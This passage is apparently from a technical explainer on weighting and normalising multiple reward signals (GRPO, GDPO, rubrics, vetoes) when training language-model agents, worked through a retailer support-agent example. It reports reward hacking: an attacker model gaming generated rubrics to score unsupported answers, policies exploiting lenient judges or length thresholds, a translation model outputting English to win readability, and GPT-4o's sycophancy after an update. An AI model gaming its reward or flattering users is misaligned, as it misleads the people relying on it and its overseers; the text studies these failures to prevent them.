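Answer A scores (5 + 1) / 9 = 0.67 and answer B scores (2 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 0.44. With equal weights, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.75, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Both answers meet the length criterion, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A ranks higher only if the return limit has more weight than the next step and the greeting combined.

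Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Not All Criteria Matter*, in which an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong one with a heading and a friendly closing. They also point out that overlapping criteria reward the same quality several times. If the retailer's rubric asked for a greeting, a warm opening and a friendly tone, a single "Hi, thanks for writing!" might satisfy all three.

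Some criteria describe faults, such as promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and have negative weights. *RuACT* (2026) describes a reward that reverses the verdict *s* on such a criterion and makes its weight positive, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. For a weight of −3, this replaces −3*s* with 3(1 − *s*), which is always 3 higher. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the change has no effect on training.

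People can set the weights by class of criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication (something the answer must not do), and each class has a higher base weight than the one before. A language model can also assign weights, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) warns that these weights may overemphasise secondary behaviour. The paper instead searches for weights under which the rubric ranks past rollouts in the same order as their actual results.

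*Not All Criteria Matter* has a language model compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders because the order can affect its choice. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. A program puts these ratios in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as the weights, so that they fit the comparisons as closely as possible. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model is shown its earlier reasons and repeats them.

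Suppose the model ranks the return limit above the next step and the next step above the greeting. With α = 3, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and answer A gets the higher reward. With α = 2, they are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and answer B gets the higher reward, 0.51 to 0.49. The model supplies only the order, so the developer's choice of α can still determine which answer gets the higher reward. On six sets of paired answers, the method matched the recorded preferences more often than equal weights did, and training with it also produced better policies.

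More elaborate weights don't always help. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge wrote for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness changed by no more than a point. The fixed weights were chosen deliberately, so this result is not evidence for equal weights.

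### Where rules and rubrics come from

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for the medical benchmark HealthBench. This is expensive if every question needs its own rubric, so many developers have a language model write the rubric from the question. Developers can also extract criteria from existing human feedback. AutoLibra extracts them from written comments, and Wang and Xiong's AutoRule extracts them from preference pairs, which don't come with reasons.

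AutoRule shows a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, two answers and asks it to justify the preferred one. The model then extracts general rules from its own chain of reasoning. After repeating this for 256 pairs, it merges rules that say much the same thing, which typically leaves 1–2% of the original number. One of the resulting rules is to check answers against the provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation. During training, a smaller model marks each of the K rules as satisfied or not, and the total reward is

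r_total = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K + r_RM − β · KL

where r_RM is the score from an ordinary reward model and the last term is the KL penalty. In the main experiments, Wang and Xiong multiplied the rule score by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to bring it to the same scale as the reward model. GRPO cancels the 7.5, but the 10 acts as a reward weight.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, a judge preferred the answers of Llama-3-8B trained this way to GPT-4 Turbo's 21.6% of the time, after a correction for length. The best model trained with GRPO and the reward model alone reached 16.8%. The gain was smaller on the dataset that supplied the rules, at about one percentage point, from 76.1% to 77.2%.

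The rules account for only part of the improvement. The checking model was also told to mark a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise. Without this condition and the rescaling, the win rate fell to 14.5%, below the baseline. A variant that lacked only one of the two scored 16.5%, still slightly below the baseline. Before the correction for length, however, that variant had a higher win rate than the full method, 21.6% against 18.6%, so which reward looks better depends on whether the evaluation corrects for length.

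### Attacking generated rubrics

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models reward honest answers when the evidence cannot settle the question. Each of their 169 tasks has a closed set of documents, a question that calls for a conclusion the documents don't support, and a certificate listing the claims an honest answer may and may not include.

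The model that writes the rubric gets the question and the documents, but not the certificate. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one, and a separate checking model compares the attacker's answer with the certificate. The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as well as the honest one.

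One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so an honest answer explains that one can't derive such a figure from them. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no probability. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

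Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates withstood all 45 attacks, so these tasks can be scored safely if somebody first works out what the evidence supports. Asking the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failures. On the hard tasks, Opus 5's rate fell from 36% to 22% and Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%.

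The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model checks the attacks. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the measured success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the attacker, a policy in training doesn't see the rubric, but it can arrive at the same answers by trial and error. The retailer should expect this problem whenever a customer wants a definite yes or no that its documents can't give.

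### Scoring a whole rollout

A judge can also read the agent's searches, tool results and reasoning, and so distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Agent-RRM to do this. Without a reference answer, it writes its reasoning about a rollout, then a short critique of the flaws and a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on a larger model's judgements, so it may also have learned that model's errors.

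They gave the score a weight of 0.3 and added it to a check of the final answer:

R = R_rule + 0.3 × R_model

If the check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one, because the score adds at most 0.3. But when every rollout in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the 0.3 weight, and Agent-RRM's score alone determines the update. Without that score, the policy would learn nothing from such a group, so the score's benefit and the risk from a mistaken score are both greatest there.

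In a further version, the agent tries each question, reads Agent-RRM's critique and tries again, and training compares all the attempts together. The finished agent works without critiques. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Reward used in training | GAIA (tasks that need search and tools) | WebWalkerQA (finding answers on websites) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 94.5 |
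| With Agent-RRM's score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 94.1 |
| With its score and critique | 43.7 | 46.2 | 95.1 |

The score alone made little difference on these three benchmarks. The gain on GAIA, from 34.0% to 36.9%, would be three more correct answers on a set of 103 questions, a size that fits the percentages. The gain was larger on xbench, another search benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. The critiques helped more on GAIA, though the extra attempts may account for part of that.

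Agent-RRM only reads the rollout, whereas the verifier in Zhang, Fu and colleagues' *AgentV-RL* (2026) can also use tools. It checks a solution forwards, from the premises to the conclusion, and backwards, from the conclusion to the conditions of the problem. In each direction, it plans its checks, carries them out with the help of Python code, and gives a verdict. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check in both directions, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A verifier for the support agent could similarly look up the purchase date and search for the returns policy itself.

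The verifier had to pick the best of 128 candidate solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and its picks were correct 79.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues highlight a gain of 25.2 points, but that is over a reward model that scores only complete answers and reached 53.8%. The best reward model that scores individual steps reached 70.2%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the model family from which the researchers built the verifier, reached 72.4%. The verifier beat that model by 6.6 points, but each check used about 8,300 tokens instead of 2,600 and took 323 seconds instead of 119. The researchers also showed that the verifier's criticism helps another model revise its solutions, but they did not use its scores to train a policy.

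### From comparing agents to training them

A score that ranks two agents correctly may still be a bad reward. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If one agent is right 60% of the time and another 70%, their scores are 62% and 71.5%, so the better agent still scores higher. But suppose the policy attempts a question 64 times and is wrong every time. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that it accepts at least one of these answers. On average it accepts about three, and if it accepts exactly three, each gets an advantage of about 4.5, the same as a right answer would get in its place.

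Suppose the judge accepts 5% of an agent's wrong answers, and training rewards them. If those answers passed by luck, the updates will largely cancel out over many questions. But they may have passed because they share some feature, such as a confident sentence that names a policy page. Each update then makes that feature more common, and the judge accepts more than 5% of wrong answers. This doesn't happen when the judge is only used to compare two fixed agents, because the agents don't learn from its scores.

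This can happen even when the score contains no random errors. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, designed a measure of how well an AI tutor adapts its teaching. The tutor plans five activities and makes five choices for each, such as how much support to give. The measure scores each choice against the learner's initial situation and averages the results. Because the measure does not account for changes in the learner between activities, the tutor gets the highest score by repeating the best choices in all five.

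After the researchers fine-tuned a model to correct the tutor's weakest plans, the average score on those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which version produced each plan, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The fine-tuned model repeated the same choices in every case. The study shows that maximizing the measure produces poor plans, but because it didn't use reinforcement learning, it doesn't show how quickly a policy trained on rewards would start producing them.

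Thresholds cause a related problem, as *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found for automated driving. A score with a threshold doesn't distinguish between values on the same side of it. The retailer's 120-word limit does no harm when used to compare two agents that usually write 60 words, but in training the policy can pad every reply to 119 words without lowering its score.

Average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is safe to train on. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots, recommends testing how a reward model scores the policy's own failures compared with its other attempts. One reward model in the study did not account for which object an instruction named, so it could overrate a robot that performed the right action on the wrong object. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that the test questions should resemble those used in training.

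The retailer could have its current agent answer a few hundred past questions several times each, identify the wrong replies by hand, and check whether the reward ranks them below the right replies to the same questions. It would need to repeat the test as the policy changes, because a new version makes new mistakes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues used a cheap judge to score every rollout. Every 20 training steps, a second judge that cost 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but then the second judge's fell while the cheap judge's kept rising.

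## Combining several signals with fixed weights

In the simplest weighted sum, the retailer chooses the weights before training and does not change them. In the version that *DVAO* (2026) describes, the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the agent gives four answers to the headphones question. Answer A states the 14-day limit bluntly and names the right page. B states the same limit more kindly but adds advice that the documents only partly support. C gives the limit as 30 days and quotes the general returns page. D also gives 30 days and adds details that appear in none of the documents. The table keeps the weights for correctness and support at 0.5 and 0.3, raises the approval weight from 0.2 to 0.8, and leaves out cost.

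| Answer | Correctness | Document support | Predicted approval | Total at 0.2 | Total at 0.6 | Total at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

A's first total, for example, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.81. At an approval weight of 0.6, B scores higher than A. At 0.8, the wrong answer C also scores higher than A, and GRPO gives C an advantage of 0.22 and A only 0.03. The update makes C more probable and barely raises the probability of A, the right answer with the best support.

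The ranking changes only at certain approval weights. B passes A at 0.3, and the order then stays the same until C passes A at about 0.76. If the retailer tried only 0.4 and 0.7, it would see the same ranking both times and might conclude that the approval weight hardly matters.

As with Agent-RRM's score, the original weights prevent a wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one, because support and approval together add at most 0.5. This works only if every signal stays between 0 and 1, and a reward model's raw score may fall outside that range.

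### Stated and effective weights

A signal's effective weight is its influence on the update, which depends on both its stated weight in the formula and how much the signal varies between rollouts, because GRPO learns only from differences. A rough estimate is the stated weight times the signal's standard deviation, rescaled so the weights sum to 100%. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness, 0.21 for support and 0.25 for approval, so the stated weights of 50%, 30% and 20% become effective weights of about 69%, 17% and 14%.

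Signals can also reinforce or oppose each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a very large group the correlation between signal i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the signal (after weighting, if it has a weight), σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the signal's covariances with the others. For two unrelated signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the update nearly ignores the first.

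Applied to the four answers with the original weights, the formula gives 0.97 for correctness, 0.44 for support and −0.73 for approval. Although approval has a positive weight, the update shifts the agent towards answers that customers would like less, because the popular answers to this question are wrong. The retailer would want that here, but it can't tell from the weight alone whether training will raise or lower approval.

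A signal may also vary a lot because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a simple choice among 50 actions with three rewards. Each reward rose with the action's true value, but the noise in the three had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Erratic scores from a judge could gain influence over training in the same way.

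In a more realistic test, they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned no Japanese, only a simple English paraphrase, which the readability measure scored at 0.99. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. However, the judge preferred the GRPO versions of two other models to their originals.

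Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, describe a similar imbalance in training an agent to talk with people who have dementia. The score for completing the care task has a variance of about 4.0, while the signal for changes in the patient's distress has a variance of only 0.3, because most turns don't change it. The paper puts the distress signal's contribution below 10%, which is right as a share of the variance. By standard deviation it would be about a fifth, so a signal's "effective weight" depends on the measure used.

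Approval can also gain influence during training while its weight stays fixed. As the agent improves, it will give only right answers to more questions, and on those questions only support and approval determine the update.

### Normalising each signal separately

Adding the signals before normalising can also give answers with different totals the same advantage. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia show this with two rollouts and two signals that are each either 0 or 1. A wrong, unsupported answer scores 0, a correct but unsupported one scores 1, and a correct, supported one scores 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the two totals, so when the other rollout scores 0, an answer that scores 2 gets the same advantage as one that scores 1.

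Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each signal separately within the group, then adds the weighted results:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

It finally normalises these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding signals doesn't make the updates larger. Before that last step, the advantages in the two-rollout example are:

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
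|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one signal and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout zero advantage and the policy learns nothing from them. With equal weights, GDPO also gives zero advantages because the two normalised signals are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues state that it would give non-zero ones.

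*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to different combinations of scores whenever their weighted totals are equal, whereas separate normalisation usually doesn't. This isn't obviously a fault in GRPO. If the retailer sets weights of 0.3 for support and 0.2 for approval, it is willing to give up 0.2 of support for 0.3 of approval, so two answers that differ by exactly that much should earn the same reward. The stronger argument for separate normalisation is that people rarely know the scales of their signals well enough to intend the exact trade-offs their weights imply.

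*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also argues that if one signal tends to rise when the other falls, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation then turns noise into large advantages.

Separate normalisation brings the effective weights closer to the stated ones, but this can surprise a developer who chose weights under the old method. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, GRPO gives answer C, which is wrong, an advantage of −0.62. If GDPO's sums are scaled to the same spread within the group, C gets −0.09, because correctness no longer gets extra weight from its large standard deviation. C then overtakes A at an approval weight of 0.42 rather than 0.76, so the retailer would have to choose its weights again.

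Separate normalisation also exaggerates small differences. If four answers have predicted approval of 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61, it turns these into −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same values that a clear split between right and wrong answers would produce. The small constant in the denominator helps only if the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

Song and colleagues replace each score with its rank in the group, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The benefit is that one unusual rollout has less influence. They argue that ordinary normalisation is unfair when nine of ten rollouts tie at 0 and one scores 1, because all nine get a negative advantage. Ranking still gives the nine a negative advantage. They get −0.11 instead of −0.33, and the tenth gets 1 instead of 3, so the proportions are the same.

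The experimental results mostly favour normalising each reward separately. Ichihara and colleagues' method is nearly the same as GDPO but lacks adjustable weights and the final step. It raised the judge's preference for Llama's Japanese translations from 35.6% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in the right format. Over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which also separates a total of 1 from a total of 2, reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

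*Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of adding and normalising the signals, keeping the prompts, random seeds and size of the advantages the same. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each signal was normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when the signals were added first. *LightningRL* (2026) found that separate normalisation left fewer pairs of rollouts with nearly equal advantages, though finer distinctions are useful only if the signals are reliable enough to support them. Developers have also begun using separate normalisation for retrieval, as in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent with a weighted sum of GDPO's normalised advantages.

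### When one signal is easier than another

Even with scale and spread under control, a policy may find one signal much easier to raise than another. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, and staying within 4,000 tokens earned a second reward, whose weight they varied from 1.0 down to 0.25. In a separate set of runs they paid the length reward only if the answer was also correct:

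r_length = 1 if the response is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise

They call this a conditioned reward. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over-long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
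| For any short answer | 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| For any short answer | 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| For any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Only for correct short answers | 1.0 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Only for correct short answers | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Cutting the ordinary length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25, where at least 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. The weight may have had some effect on accuracy, which rose by about one point with each cut under GRPO, but one point is less than a third of a problem on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

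Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* for Qwen3-8B, which they trained with GRPO for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Halving the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 left average accuracy at about 83% and reduced average length only from 701 to 650 tokens.

This is probably partly because GRPO cancels the length weight whenever all the answers to a problem are wrong, as it did with the weight on Agent-RRM's score. GDPO multiplies by the weight after normalising each signal, so this cancellation can't explain GDPO's results.

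Liu and colleagues' explanation is that length is the easier goal. When they trained a smaller model, both methods reached almost the full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A policy can learn to shorten its answers to every problem at once, but it has no comparable way to make them correct. If stopping early is easy, a small length reward may be enough to teach it.

With a weight of 1.0, the ordinary reward gives a short wrong answer 1 point, as much as a long correct one, while the conditioned reward gives the short wrong answer nothing. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the model's accuracy before training, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. That increase makes sense because a wrong answer no longer loses points for being long. On an easier set of problems, where the model was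 right 94% of the time, only 1.4% of answers were too long.

Under GRPO the condition helped less. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of over-long answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Cutting the weight on the ordinary length reward to 0.25 gave the same accuracy with only 4.9% over-long. Liu and colleagues also find that the weights behave more predictably once the reward has a condition. GRPO's over-long share did climb steadily as the weight fell, but GDPO's jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at a weight of 0.75 and then hardly moved.

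For the retailer, the natural condition is to count predicted approval only when the answer is correct. With an approval weight of 0.8, A and B would keep their totals of 0.93 and 1.13, while C would fall from 0.96 to 0.24 and D from 0.68 to 0.12. No approval weight, however large, could then lift a wrong answer above a right one. (The same device can restrict a bonus for searching to rollouts that end in a correct answer.)

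The condition makes the correctness check more important. If a faulty verifier accepted C, C would gain 1.22 points instead of 0.5 because it would also receive the approval reward. When every answer to a question is wrong, the agent also learns nothing about which one treats the customer better.

### Vetoes

Some faults are serious enough that no other quality should make up for them. The retailer might accept a curt answer if it is accurate, but not an accurate answer that reveals another customer's address. A weighted sum can still give the answer that reveals the address a high reward if its other scores are high enough.

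Song and colleagues make this objection to GDPO. Their agent earns up to 8 points for advancing a care task, such as getting a patient to take medication. A safety judge flags conversations in which the agent proposes, endorses or permits something dangerous, or pressures a patient who is already distressed. They argue that if safety is just another normalised signal, a conversation that scores 8 with a violation could get a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

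An unsafe conversation can still earn a higher total reward than a safe one, but not in every group. After normalisation, the safety signal separates safe from unsafe conversations by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group with a violation. The gap is 3.3 when one conversation in ten is unsafe and 2.0 when half are. A three-point lead on the care task outweighs a gap of 2.0 only if the task scores have a standard deviation below 1.5, although good scores on the remaining signals could help close the gap. A worse problem is that the penalty is weakest when half the conversations are unsafe and disappears when all of them are.

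Their alternative is a veto on the advantage itself:

advantage = performance advantage, if there is no violation
advantage = −16, if there is a violation

With the ranked signals, the performance advantage always lies between −5 and 5, so an unsafe conversation ranks below every safe one regardless of performance. Every conversation still gets −16 if the whole group is unsafe.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 scenarios with a simulated patient and tested it on 200 others. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored the results:

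| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method with the veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The full method adds ranking and a reward for each turn in which the patient becomes calmer or less resistant. On its own, the veto slightly lowered quality, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious policy. With the other changes in place, it did not measurably lower quality. The methods without a veto used a safety penalty of 5 instead of 16, so the larger penalty may account for some of the improvement.

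A veto in training also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour afterwards. About one conversation in 50 still contained a violation, and all the patients were simulated. A good answer that the safety judge wrongly flags gets the same −16 as a dangerous one. The retailer should probably keep vetoes for a few faults that it can define narrowly and check reliably. For a limit on an average, such as "no more than 1% of answers may lack support", a method called a Lagrange multiplier instead adjusts the weight during training.

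### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

Trying more weights won't, in general, give a retailer every sensible compromise between its goals, even with perfect signals and training.

The usual way to describe the available compromises is the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Imagine that training could produce three versions of the support agent:

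| Version | Correctness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three are on the front, because none of them is at least as good as another on both goals. If correctness has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, P scores 0.2 + 0.7w, R scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and Q always scores 0.5. P and R tie at 0.55 when w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than that, so Q never has the highest score. If the retailer gradually raised the approval weight, the highest-scoring version would switch directly from P to R.

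Lu and colleagues explain this geometrically. On a chart with one goal on each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Finding the best version means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. The line can touch the front only where it bulges outwards, so it can't reach Q, which sits in the hollow between P and R. With more than two goals, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the argument is the same.

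Requiring a minimum score on each goal can select a version that the weighted sum would not. If the retailer requires at least 0.4 on both correctness and approval, Q is the only version that qualifies.

If the retailer cares only about average scores, a mixture can fill the hollow. An agent that behaved like P for half its customers and like R for the other half would average 0.55 on both goals, which is better than Q. A mixture doesn't solve the problem if every customer should get an acceptable answer. Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because the link between a model's parameters and its scores is so irregular, and they address it by changing the weights during training. Their argument proves that fixed weights can miss some compromises, but not that a particular company's goals have a hollow between them. The retailer could check by training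 versions with several different weights and plotting their scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of a new signal upsetting the balance among existing ones is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published its account of the update on 2 May, a week after releasing it.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. It acknowledges that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. For this update, it combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory from earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI had reason to think the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would be useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

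Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

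The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

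OpenAI could take these facts from its own records, but it is less certain about the cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

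OpenAI's explanation is consistent with what happens when a developer adds a signal to a weighted sum. Under Ichihara and colleagues' method, each of two unrelated signals has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Adding a third reduces this to 0.58, even though the first two are unchanged. If the new signal also opposes an old one, as approval opposes correctness in the headphones example, the old signal's correlation falls further. But OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, how it combined the signals, or a comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward and how much from the other changes.

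The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval should score well on these, whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' unease was more informative because it didn't come from the signal that training had just rewarded.

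OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, broaden its offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. Some releases would have an extra trial phase with volunteer users, and the company would explain even small updates more fully. These changes make OpenAI more likely to stop a bad model before release. In its account, however, OpenAI does not commit to stop using thumbs up and down as a reward, or to limit their weight.

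## Adjusting the weights during training

A developer can have a program change the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance, usually because a policy learns some signals faster than others. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one goal at a time, its answers became shortest at about step 165, but their clarity peaked only after step 240. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model was trained to call software tools. Its score for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and its score for correct format began to climb quickly only after that.

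Once a signal levels off, the remaining differences between rollouts may be mostly noise, but with fixed weights they still influence the update.

### Rewarding progress on several goals at once

Lu and colleagues tried two methods. The first keeps the developer's weights fixed and multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on progress. After each training step, a program tests the policy on a validation set of questions kept out of training and compares the policy's scores with those of the best earlier versions.

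The measure of progress is the gain in hypervolume. With two goals, the hypervolume is the area of the chart that lies below and to the left of at least one version. Suppose training has produced versions P and R from the earlier example, with correctness and approval of 0.9 and 0.2 for P and 0.2 and 0.9 for R. Each covers a rectangle of area 0.18, and the two overlap by 0.04, so together they cover 0.32. Adding Q, which scores 0.5 on both goals, raises the area to 0.41. Q therefore counts as progress, although no fixed weights would make it the highest-scoring version. The factor is

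factor = 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Q's gain of 0.09 gives a factor of 0.63, and a version with no gain gets 0.5. The program applies the factor to the rewards in the next step.

The factor multiplies every signal equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them. It makes updates larger after progress and smaller otherwise. But under GRPO it shouldn't affect their size, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor. Lu and colleagues tested it with both GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm whose basic form has no such division. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, averaged over the best versions from each run.

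| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, with factor (%) | Tokens, fixed | Tokens, with factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, favouring accuracy | 83.2 | 85.0 | 701 | 619 |
| GRPO, equal | 83.2 | 82.5 | 687 | 683 |
| GRPO, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.7 | 84.0 | 650 | 731 |
| REINFORCE, favouring accuracy | 78.9 | 80.5 | 837 | 827 |
| REINFORCE, equal | 79.8 | 78.8 | 872 | 837 |
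| REINFORCE, favouring brevity and clarity | 77.8 | 79.0 | 676 | 618 |

Accuracy fell in both comparisons with equal weights. For REINFORCE, Lu and colleagues found that equal weights produced higher factors, and they suspect that the updates became too aggressive. That can't explain the GRPO results if the factor cancels, and those differences may be variation between runs. The REINFORCE results are also uncertain, because runs with identical settings learned at such different speeds that the researchers ran each condition three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

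### Following the gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method changes the weights themselves. Each signal i has a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that signal fastest. A training step moves the parameters along the weighted sum of these gradients. The method looks for weights that make the next step raise the plain sum of all the signals as much as possible. For a small step, the increase in that sum is approximately

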